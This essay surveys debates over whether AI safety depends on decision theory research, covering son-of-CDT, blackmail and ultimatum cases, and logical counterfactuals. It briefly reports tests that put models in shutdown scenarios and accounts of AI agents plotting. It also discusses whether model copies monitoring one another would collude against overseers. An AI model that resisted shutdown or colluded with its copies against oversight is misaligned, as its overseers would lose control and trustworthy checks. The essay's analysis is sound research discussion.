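Bensinger's list of what a builder can't do without the theory suggests a test for other theories, and probability theory clearly passes it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test gives the right result 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Anyone who knows Bayes' rule can work out that only about 9% of positive results come from sick people. They can also predict, before anyone writes the code, that a diagnostic program will fail if it ignores how rare the disease is, and say by how much and why.

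In simple cases, decision theory can predict and explain an agent's behavior. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, one can tell from the formula for causal decision theory alone that the two copies will defect, and why. But the analyst has to know the agent's formula and have a correct graph of what depends on what. Functional decision theory did not include a general method for drawing that graph, and a neural network doesn't come with a formula for its choices.

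A solution would therefore have to include at least a method for logical counterfactuals that different people could apply to a new problem and get the same answer. To help AI developers in the way Bensinger hoped, it would also have to predict something about a real system that the developers would otherwise have missed. Theorists have met neither condition, though they have made some weaker progress. In 2021, Garrabrant divided the dispute over FDT into three independent questions, which cleared up a confusion about the theories but not about any AI system.

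Demski's view makes success even harder to recognise. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reprints a 2018 remark in which he said he didn't think there was a true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting this, and because safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused. If there is no true theory, researchers can't show they have finished by finding it. They have to show that they can do something they couldn't do before.

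Developers have achieved more by trial and error than the rocket comparison might suggest. Dai quoted Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, on the company's methods in January 2026. One AI system puts the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges what it does. Leike called this very imperfect but the best measure available, and reported that fairly simple changes to training had reduced one kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero. Dai contrasted this with the "evil plotting" of AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for them, and concluded that the companies' methods were far from robust in unfamiliar conditions. Both observations fit Bensinger's argument, since developers may be good at fixing the faults they test for but bad at predicting the next one, though neither involves a fault that UDT or FDT would have predicted.

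### Dai's reasons

Dai explained his own interest in decision theory in 2019, following Bensinger's example. He gave four uses for the research:

- learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether real progress in decision theory is possible and what kind of thinking produces it
- understanding how AI systems could fail because of flawed decision procedures
- making progress on related puzzles, such as free will, logical uncertainty and anthropic reasoning, which is about what to infer from one's own existence and situation
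- putting human rationality on firmer foundations.

He did not expect the research to produce a finished theory for an AI to follow, or to help prove that an AI's decision-making was free of flaws. He doubted that humans could settle the subject definitively enough in the foreseeable future. Nobody has a formal definition of a "decision theoretic flaw", and any proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can only keep looking for flaws, and they can never be sure they have found them all.

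He concluded that a superintelligent AI must be able to find and fix such flaws itself. That requires it to be good at philosophy, so he wanted more work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. In the comments he compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than attacking the number directly. He also guessed that metaphilosophy leaves more room for error. People don't seem to have a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one if they kept improving it, but they may well have a way of doing philosophy that would.

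One commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its flaws if they couldn't check that it had none. Another thought the idea was circular, because people would need safe AI to solve a problem and need the solution to make AI safe. Dai replied that he saw no feasible alternative. He expected disaster if people built superintelligent AI and philosophy didn't keep up with other kinds of progress. He would have preferred a worldwide agreement to wait until people had studied every aspect of AI safety, but did not think it likely.

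Yudkowsky had taken nearly the opposite view in 2012. He was sceptical of any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its designers couldn't answer themselves. He thought such questions were hard because nobody knew what procedure would give the right answer, and that with the right procedure people could probably find the answer using little computing power. If that is true, humans have to solve decision theory before they build the AI. If Dai is also right that they can't do so in time, that is an argument against building it.

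Dai drew a similar conclusion when he was later asked about the most important applications of UDT to alignment. He said they were indirect. In his view, the research shows that decision theory is hard and that people are unlikely to get it right without a pause in AI development. He also thinks that an AI could get decision theory wrong in subtle ways. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long while deciding how to bargain, which would give the other agent an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.

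Dai's case therefore differs from Bensinger's in what the research has to achieve. Bensinger needs researchers to understand counterfactuals and coordination better before developers build AGI, and the developers to use what the researchers learn. Dai can count even a failure as useful, because it is evidence about how hard philosophy is. Dai also noted that Bensinger did not seem to share, or chose not to emphasise, his doubt that humans can settle the subject. But Dai's argument gives less support to a large research program, because once people accept that the problem is hard, another ten years of failure would add little evidence.

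Dai found decision theory more tractable than some problems, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having good or bad experiences. A decision theory has to solve many puzzles at once, so progress is easier to recognize. He admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this, and he didn't claim that decision theory deserved more effort than other problems. His later interests are closer to metaphilosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

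### What each argument needs to be true

Rice and Manheim sorted the arguments for MIRI's theoretical agenda into four kinds. Their classification covers the whole agenda, including world-models and logical uncertainty, but it also works for decision theory alone.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Who has made it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental use | Some knowledge that helps with AI safety | Dai | The benefit outweighs any harm from speeding up AI |
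| Removing confusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a finished theory | Bensinger, Soares, Demski, Yudkowsky | Even an imprecise theory helps to align AI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AI from the ground up | Demski, who expects it to be possible eventually | An exact theory exists, people can find it, and it helps with aligning AGI |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth | Such a theory exists even for systems that nobody designed to be understood |

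Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can use it as a basis for further theories, as in physics. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, useful for the case at hand but too loose to build on. Their last two arguments, precise specification and prediction, differ in which AI systems people must be able to satisfactorily understand and predict. Precise specification requires this for at least one advanced system, which its designers may choose for that purpose. Prediction requires it for every system, including an opaque neural network that someone else has trained.

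The three arguments other than incidental use are meant to show that this research should have priority over other safety work. Rice and Manheim therefore add to each the condition that research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed. This is a large assumption, and discoveries in decision theory can't establish it. Incidental use doesn't need the assumption, but without it the argument can't justify putting decision theory first.

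Their version of the confusion argument is also stronger than Bensinger's. They define it as the claim that there is no hope of aligning AI until people are less confused about agency. Demski's "fairly hopeless" comes close. Bensinger claims only that developers would be flying blind "to a significantly greater extent". His claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether a few researchers should study Newcomb's problem or neural networks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from real systems to help much.

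Dai only partly fits the classification. Rice and Manheim place him under incidental use because of his point about flawed decision procedures, but his hope of learning how philosophy makes progress is a separate argument. They also report that in comments from 2012 he gave the risk of speeding up AI as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. So at least one of the subject's main authors had a reason to leave it years before MIRI did.

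### Copies and coordination in AI strategy

A more recent defence is based on how often the subject comes up. In 2026, a discussion on Eli Tyre's LessWrong page began with the question of why MIRI, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, had thought it so important to solve decision theory in advance, when a self-improving AI might notice and repair the flaws in its own decision theory. Yudkowsky had answered in 2018 that a CDT agent would build successors that others could still exploit.

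One participant defended the research on other grounds. They said decision theory came up at least once in nearly every conversation they had about technical safety or AI strategy. When they imagined being as confused about CDT as they thought economists were, they made "very dumb and wrong predictions" about what many copies of an AI would do when trying to coordinate. They compared having no agreed answer to how people must have felt before probability theory existed.

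Companies run many copies of the same model, and may use one copy to check the work of another. Whether the copies would cooperate against their overseers is a practical version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In a thread on Dai's page, a commenter reported that decision theory had recently come up in conversations with two safety researchers about this question. It seemed obvious to the commenter that the models wouldn't all defect against one another, but unclear how they would avoid it.

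The discussion on Tyre's page contained a similar dispute. One participant thought that decision theories are more like values than beliefs, so sufficiently intelligent agents need not end up with the same one. Another found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. The reply was that a CDT agent would change itself to cooperate with its twin, but would still differ from an EDT agent that had changed itself. The two sides could not settle this by appealing to any accepted theory.

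A critic answered that this was a good argument for understanding the basic points, but not for developing new theories. Forecasting what AI systems will do, the critic said, requires facts about the theories they might follow, and a theory designed for extreme cases may not help. Supporters of the research replied that smart people still disagree about these basic points, that nobody has formalised them, and that arguments often depend on them. Mathematicians study limiting cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones, and decision theory is no better understood in the ordinary cases.

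The disagreements show that people lack an agreed theory, but they don't show that more research would produce one. The rejoinder's author accepted this. In MIRI's position 15 years earlier, they would probably have thought decision theory worth quite a bit of investment, in case the solution was fairly simple. It had not proved simple, and they no longer thought the problem worth much more of their own time because they did not expect a quick breakthrough.

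## The case that safe AI does not depend on solving decision theory

People who thought AI safety did not depend on decision theory research gave three reasons: trained AI systems may not resemble the theory's ideal reasoners, other safety research looked more likely to help, and an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous might be able to repair its own decision theory. Most of the technical dispute has been about self-repair, because theorists can work out how an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would modify itself, and it would fix only part of its decision theory.

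### Trained systems and ideal reasoners

Rohin Shah found Bensinger's 2018 explanation of MIRI's interest in decision theory reasonable, but he did not plan to work on the subject himself. He was better suited to machine learning, and he thought the first powerful AI systems might not look like the good reasoners that MIRI studied. He also thought that the research was hard and that MIRI might not finish it before powerful AI arrived.

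Shah's examples were DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, a group of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. He said that UDT and logical induction (MIRI's method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) have little to do with understanding either system, and that ordinary machine learning explains them better. He expected, with less confidence, that the same would be true of the first powerful AI systems.

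Another commenter replied that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory do have a lot to do with how people build game-playing systems like these. For this commenter, the important question was whether research on embedded agency could be as successful as those theories and influence AI developers in time. Shah agreed that such success and influence would prove him wrong. He would be surprised if it happened within a short period and was unsure about a longer one.

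He also answered gsastry's suggestion that an ideal reasoner might be like a Carnot engine. He wasn't sure such an ideal exists. Even if it does, researchers would have to discover it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning, all before somebody built powerful AI by other means. He accepted that advanced agents will be hard to exploit through a series of trades, and that an observer could probably describe them as maximising some expected utility. But it doesn't follow that the AI itself computes the expected utility of every action and picks the action with the highest. If it doesn't choose that way, a theorist can't work out its choices from the formula for CDT, EDT or FDT.

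Shah's last point was that research on a theory of agents is urgent only if people can build powerful AI without the theory and the result would be a catastrophe. If nobody can build powerful AI without the theory, dangerous systems can't be built before it exists. Shah thought that direct work on machine learning methods would be enough to make the early systems safe, and that these systems could then help researchers with the theory before anyone built something far more powerful. He found it plausible that AI far beyond human ability would require such a theory, and also plausible that it wouldn't.

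The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, as Shah expected, and nobody designed them around a formula for rational choice. This supports his doubts about ideal reasoners. It is weaker evidence that decision theory is irrelevant to these systems, because two copies of a model can face a twin prisoner's dilemma regardless of how they work internally. It also does not rebut Bensinger's argument from confusion, which does not depend on developers building ideal reasoners.

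### Open Philanthropy's 2017 assessment

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of "highly reliable agent design", a heading under which MIRI grouped decision theory with world-models, logical uncertainty and how an agent can trust others more capable than itself. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. They found no detailed version persuasive and returned to a simple argument that people may be unable to correct a powerful AI after a certain point. According to this argument, if people don't understand how the AI should reason, they will make mistakes in designing it, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

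Dewey agreed with much of this, including most of MIRI's criticisms of CDT. His doubt was whether MIRI's research would provide the missing understanding.

| Judgement | Dewey's credence in 2017 |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature results would significantly help developers build aligned AI, if researchers do little other alignment work | about 20% |
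| Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising | about 75% |
| Mature results would significantly help, given the other research | about 10% |

His main reason for the low figures was that he could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him it had inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than that for its own theories. He also suspected that any practical approximation of an ideal theory might lose most of the properties that made the theory attractive.

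AI researchers' lack of interest was further evidence for this view. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. It tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work.

Dewey recognised that decision theory was an awkward case for this argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he put down to social dynamics and poor communication. The same factors might have kept AI researchers from taking up MIRI's wider program, but he thought the cases differed. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, while he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who thought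 well of the program.

Dewey preferred an alternative that drew on Paul Christiano's ideas, in which developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The system could then learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they don't know which decision theory is correct. If this works, an AI can choose sensibly even if no one has settled the theory. Dewey also expected that if designers did need a deeper theory, some but not all of the problems caused by lacking one would show up in earlier, weaker systems.

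Soares, replying for MIRI, compared design mistakes to a choice that the creators of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws. He expected most serious flaws in an advanced AI to stop it from working, or to leave it misaligned in a way its developers could see but not fix, rather than to cause a catastrophe. He also said that ideas from Bayesian probability had been useful in machine learning, and hoped that a good theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical facts would be similarly useful.

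Dewey still supported some of this research, since few other funders would pay for it. He thought MIRI's existing team was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its expansion. His figures cover all four subjects, so they don't show his estimate for decision theory alone, and he expected some of his judgements to turn out wrong. But a 10% chance of significant help, while reason enough to fund a small team, is a poor reason for a whole field to put the subject first.

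### What a CDT agent would change about itself

Soares and Fallenstein considered the argument that an intelligent system has reasons to improve its own decision procedure, because choosing a procedure is itself a decision. They agreed that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would remove many of its own faults, but found that it would keep some of them on purpose.

Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) faces Newcomb's problem. It can rewrite its program at 7 p.m. and will choose between the boxes later that evening. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, reads the program and then immediately fills box B or leaves it empty.

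If the predictor reads the program at 8 p.m., the agent's rewriting affects what the predictor finds. Causal reasoning now gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for a program that takes only box B and $11,000 for one that takes both, so the agent installs the one-box program.

If the predictor reads the program at 6 p.m., the rewriting comes too late to affect box B. By the usual CDT reasoning, taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000, so the agent installs a program that takes both in this case. The predictor may have left box B empty because it foresaw exactly how the agent would rewrite itself, but this doesn't change the agent's calculation.

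The program that handles both cases this way is son-of-CDT, the decision procedure a CDT agent would install in itself or its successor if it could.

| Agent | Predictor examines it after 7 p.m. | Predictor examines it before 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | takes both boxes | takes both boxes |
| Son-of-CDT | takes only box B | takes both boxes |
| FDT | takes only box B | takes only box B |

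In an early forum discussion, one person could see no motive for a CDT agent to write in an exception for predictions made before 7 p.m. Someone replied that the motive is the extra $1,000. Someone else later argued that a CDT agent should hand over to a successor that always takes one box, because such a successor would gain more resources. That successor would find box B full more often, but a CDT agent at 7 p.m. doesn't count a full box as an effect of its choice if the predictor filled it an hour earlier. The agent therefore expects exactly $1,000 more from the successor with the exception.

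*Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, adds that later generations keep the same cutoff. If son-of-CDT builds further agents, they too will care whether a predictor's knowledge of them depends on the moment when the first CDT agent wrote the new program. They have no more reason than their parent did to drop this cutoff.

The test is whether the rewriting could have causally influenced the prediction, and clock time is a simplification of that. A predictor who works at 9 p.m. from a copy of the program he stole at 6 p.m. counts as predicting before the change. So does one too far away for any signal from the agent to reach him in time.

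Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case shows how this could be expensive. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system has all this information, and it can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides.

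If the researcher could tell from the original code that the system would rewrite itself to refuse, he would not release the virus. A CDT agent does not rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher bases his prediction on the original code, so the agent treats that prediction as independent of anything it does now. Let s be the probability it gives to the virus being released. It expects to lose s × $150 million if it commits to refusing and s × $100 million if it remains willing to pay, so the commitment appears to cost s × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid having the commitment installed. The researcher can predict that the agent will not commit, so he releases the virus and collects the money.

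An updateless version of CDT has the same weakness. It chooses a policy before it learns about the virus, so it would refuse to pay a blackmailer who predicts its behavior from its current code. But it still considers only the causal effects of its policy, which don't include a prediction made from code the researcher already has. To refuse in that case too, the agent has to treat its choice as the output of a computation that the researcher is also running, as FDT does.

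### Cohen and Yudkowsky on the ultimatum game

Michael Cohen started the 2018 Facebook discussion in which Yudkowsky made his comparison with sorting algorithms. He argued that these weaknesses hardly matter for AI safety. He put the chance of a good outcome for humanity above 99% if people built a superintelligent AI with the right goals that used CDT. He knew that the AI would soon replace CDT, and he trusted it to choose the replacement. Cohen agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else. He wanted to shift effort from decision theory to other theoretical problems, such as how to specify goals about the outside world, because he would be surprised if anyone aligned an AI without solving those.

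Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. He imagined a CDT agent making the proposal to an agent that uses a logical decision theory, his general name for FDT and its relatives. The logical agent predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats this refusal as fixed, reasons that keeping one cent is better than getting nothing, and offers $9.99.

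Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could replace itself with an unexploitable successor before any such opponent appeared. Yudkowsky said it couldn't, because the logical agent can simulate the CDT agent in advance and work out which successor the CDT agent would build if it expected a refusal regardless of its choice. The CDT agent sees no connection between its choice of successor and that simulation, so it expects a successor that never offers more than $5 to get nothing. It therefore builds one that offers $9.99, and every later successor inherits the same weakness.

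Even Yudkowsky, the leading defender of decision theory research, did not claim that every safe AI needs a better decision theory than causal decision theory (CDT). He concluded that CDT was unsuitable for the most ambitious alignment projects, such as having an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on it. But he thought a first AI should instead do some limited job that stops the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world, and he conceded that a suitably restricted AI could run on CDT.

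Cohen then objected that son-of-CDT is ill-defined. If the term covers every agent built after a CDT agent has existed, it covers all future agents, because some human has surely reasoned that way already. An FDT agent whose programmer had a CDT ancestor would then also get only a cent. And if the logical agent would treat some kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind. Son-of-CDT could therefore be "literally anything", depending on which adversaries the CDT agent expects. Yudkowsky replied that it is a particular algorithm and as well defined as CDT itself.

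Soares and Fallenstein define the successor of a causal decision theory (CDT) agent as one that, from time t onwards, does whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals its parent would have used at t. This is precise enough to settle the box and blackmail cases. But what the CDT agent builds depends on its surroundings. If it expected to meet someone who gives large rewards to programs that choose the first option in alphabetical order, it would build a program that chooses that way.

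The argument about the ultimatum game also requires the logical agent to base its refusal on what it knows about the original CDT agent. If it examines only the successor, building a tough successor causes it to accept less, so a CDT agent will build one. In the discussion, Linda Linsefors asked how the logical agent would know the successor's history, and suggested that the successor could hide its origin or at least leave the other agent unsure of it. Another participant asked for a paper showing how the exploit works, and Yudkowsky referred him to a general introduction to logical decision theories. Yudkowsky had described a way the exploit could happen, but had not shown that a real opponent would know enough to carry it out. The strategy is also risky for the logical agent, because two agents that both insist on $9.99 get nothing.

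Cohen's other reply was that an AI that came first and became dominant would face no such opponent. An AI without limits on its abilities would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building a challenger. Even if its abilities were limited, Cohen would count the outcome as a success only if the AI could still prevent challengers. Once designers knew how to build an AI that could do so, a different decision theory would add nothing. He acknowledged that if his case rested on this point, he would have conceded a good deal.

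Cohen's reply covers rivals that people might build later, provided that one AI gets far enough ahead. It doesn't cover several comparable AI systems that different companies build at about the same time, and neither does Yudkowsky's concession, unless all of them are limited. These systems might know a lot about one another's original programs, especially if a company has published its model for anyone to download. Son-of-CDT's weakness is most likely to matter on Earth in this situation, which neither Cohen nor Yudkowsky discussed.

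Agents beyond the AI's reach are another possible exception. In a later forum discussion, a defender of CDT argued that the AI would do badly only in the short period before it built a successor, and that no new theory would do better than son-of-CDT after that. The defender added that nobody had fully defined an FDT agent. The other participant believed that most of the value an AI could create lies in parts of a multiverse that it can never causally affect, where agents might still cooperate with it because they reason in the same way. On this view, a CDT agent and all its successors would refuse to cooperate, so building one could lose nearly all of that value.

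The defender of CDT thought this meant trying to change mathematics. He suggested giving the question perhaps 0.1% of AI safety resources, then said even that seemed high. The other participant said he didn't believe he could change mathematics either, but he would still cooperate with his twin. People who give no weight to cooperation across a multiverse have much less to fear from son-of-CDT. For them, the remaining danger comes from opponents that learned about the AI before it changed itself, or that rely on what others learned then.

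### Whether intelligent agents converge on one decision theory

Son-of-CDT is evidence that self-improvement does not lead every agent to the same decision theory. A CDT agent stops at son-of-CDT, whereas an agent that starts with FDT has no reason to add son-of-CDT's exception. Soares and Fallenstein thought EDT agents would also change themselves without reaching a satisfactory theory. Some people compare this with goals, since an AI with bad goals doesn't acquire good ones just by becoming more capable.

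The 2026 discussion on Eli Tyre's page was partly about how far this comparison goes. The participant who had likened decision theories to values thought the choice of a universal prior (the probabilities a reasoner gives to all possible worlds before seeing any evidence) might also be subjective in the same way. The participant who expected greater intelligence to bring cooperation between copies accepted that a CDT agent would arrange to cooperate only with twins that its commitment could causally affect, which excludes twins too far away for light to reach.

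But they thought that this was still very different from saying that decision theories are like values. Bayesian reasoners don't always converge either, because one who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it, whatever the evidence. Reasoners do converge within broad classes of starting points, and this participant expected the same of decision theories. They guessed that all actual minds would fall into a single class, but said that they weren't confident and that nobody had studied the question. They added that the contrast with values is less sharp than it looks, because a mind only partly represents what it values and needs a lot of reasoning, some of it about decisions, to reach definite preferences.

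The two sides largely agreed on what an ideal CDT agent would do. They disagreed about whether the AI systems people actually build will start out similar enough to converge. That depends partly on training, which can change which decision theory a model prefers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports such a change in one language model.

If decision theories are like values, developers can't count on an AI to fix its own decision theory. The participant who held this view suggested a remedy that researchers already discuss for values. The AI would try to avoid actions that depend on a decision theory humans might reject after further thought, and it would help people work out their own views. The participant had no opinion on whether this approach was more promising for decision theory than for values.

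### Leaving the question to AI systems

A CDT agent that chooses its successor uses CDT to make the choice, which is why it keeps the exception for early predictions. A person who gives up CDT after thinking about the twin prisoner's dilemma is instead reasoning philosophically, and Dai hopes an AI will use this kind of reasoning to repair its own flaws. In 2019 he wrote that putting a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy seemed bad and potentially dangerous. The AI would do other work only once its philosophical reasoning supported it.

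A related proposal is that AI systems should become wiser before they do anything irreversible in very unfamiliar situations, such as bargaining with distant agents that they can predict but never contact. Humans could then postpone most work on decision theory without having to trust the first theory that an AI adopts.

One writer illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an aligned AI that has mastered every field with checkable answers. The copies agree to act on the most reasonable decision theory but can't say what makes a theory reasonable. One suggests asking copies of themselves to think about it, and the other points out that they are already doing this. They decide to look up what their developers believed and improve on it, but can't say what would count as an improvement.

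The writer argued that an AI can't test its standard for what makes a decision a catastrophic mistake in the way it can test a forecast, by comparing it with events. Its conclusions about such standards may depend on the attitudes it starts with. An AI might excel at mathematics and engineering and have no wish to overpower humans, yet start with attitudes to decision theory that its developers would reject if they thought about them for longer. Its successors could inherit those attitudes.

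Even a plan to keep the question open requires some theory. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines wisdom partly by how a reasoner should set its prior probabilities. If it later concludes that good reasoners don't use priors at all, it is still committed to the old view. The writer therefore wanted people to clarify some of these questions in advance, perhaps only at a high level, and left open how much of this work they should do.

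In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog was more optimistic, and thought it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AI systems can do good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog saw the biggest obstacle as people's general inability to verify answers to philosophical questions, which makes it less clear how an AI could learn those answers. A 2026 Forethought podcast discussed a related problem, that people may be unable to tell whether an AI is better at philosophy than they are. If they reject its moral reasoning whenever the results seem weird, they could lock in something mediocre.

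Dai has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers train AI systems with huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and these subjects offer neither. People also know too little about how philosophy makes progress to say what the training should reward. Dai worries less about an AI that settles on CDT or son-of-CDT than about one that makes subtler mistakes in bargaining.

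For this reason Dai would like a pause in AI development that ends only when people know how to build aligned AI systems that are competent at philosophy and strategy. He thinks such systems would make any later pauses much easier. Under his plan, humans would not have to finish decision theory first, but they would have to learn how to train and recognise a good philosopher. They have even less theory about how to do that than they have about decisions.

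## The case that the theory stalled on its own problems

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. MIRI had presented FDT, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance in decision theory. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, thought academic philosophers might have paid more attention to a different message, that this line of thinking had uncovered puzzles few people knew about. Decision theory used to have one major open problem, the choice between EDT and CDT in cases like Newcomb's. Dai now listed seven:

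- Selfish values: an agent who cares mainly about herself and is about to be copied wants both copies to do well, but afterwards each copy puts itself first. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents have no such values, and humans seem to have them.
- Commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do, and the related problem of how an agent could be updateless about mathematical facts.
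- Anthropic reasoning: UDT treats rival ways of reasoning about one's own existence as different preferences. Dai asked whether that is right and where the preferences come from.
- Mixed populations, in which a few CDT agents do better than the UDT agents around them.
- Game theory, which is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- Human decisions: UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, so it can treat its resemblance to other agents as a mathematical question. Humans can't do this.
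- Logical conditionals and logical counterfactuals: how to define them, and whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions.

Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these problems and considered most of them wide open. He had been trying to solve them, or hoping others would, before he mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy. In July 2026, in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he called progress "significantly stalled". He had once expected fairly rapid progress, so he had not much minded whether people read about FDT or UDT.

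### Five dollars or ten

The problem of logical counterfactuals appears even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose an agent knows her own program well enough to know that she will take the $10. To value the $5 by ordinary conditioning, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero, so the calculation gives 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent who uses logical proofs instead of probabilities can do worse and actually take the $5. Their agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

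"If I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If she finds a proof in which x is larger than y, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. The world simply pays her the bill she takes, and she knows both programs. One would expect her to find no such proof.

She does find one, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

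□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0." The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof if she searches for long enough, and since 5 is larger than 0, she will take the $5.
2. She then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and she doesn't take the $10.
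4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. She finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The agent concludes that taking the $10 would bring her nothing, which is true only because she never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since she finds the proof only if she searches for long enough. The limited time and memory of real machines is not a reason to dismiss the problem either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits.

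The problem can remain even if, as people often suggest, a real agent is always slightly unsure what she will do. If she is 95% sure that she faces this problem, the same argument can hold within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give her the wrong counterfactuals. Suppose she nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. She will then expect a right turn to go badly, whatever is down that road, because she would be malfunctioning.

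She could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but an action can have different consequences as a rare experiment than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, so theft looks profitable when she tries it, but he would not hire someone whose deliberate policy was to steal.

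Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent who proves that she won't take an action immediately takes it. As long as her logic is consistent, she can then never prove that she won't take an action, so she can't dismiss it on that ground. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a proof-based version of UDT that avoids spurious proofs about itself in a similar way. This version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering.

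The method still fails when someone uses it to analyse a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always chooses Low. One can prove that this program doesn't choose Med, so one can also prove "if it chooses Med, the outcome is 3". If the method checks Med before High, it recommends Med. For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein doubted that logical implication is the right way to make sense of logical counterfactuals.

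Demski and Garrabrant do not expect advanced AI systems to have trouble choosing between $5 and $10. Humans easily take the $10, even if they think they would have to be blind to take the $5. The problem matters to Demski and Garrabrant because the agent knows everything about a very simple world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet nobody can write down a general account of how it should do so.

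### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule creates its own problem, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes −10, and wading through the stream 0.

The version that troubles EDT uses probabilities. The agent compares her expected payoff conditional on crossing with her expected payoff conditional on not crossing. She can't condition on an action to which she gives probability zero, so she adopts the chicken rule and crosses if she ever gives crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of this rule. She is certain of whatever she can prove, so the rule would apply only if her logic were inconsistent. If her logic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency,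 so she can't rule out that it is inconsistent. But if she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, crossing should be worth about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and she should cross.

She refuses, because she can reason as follows.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so I can't be crossing because it looks better. I must be following the chicken rule.
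3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

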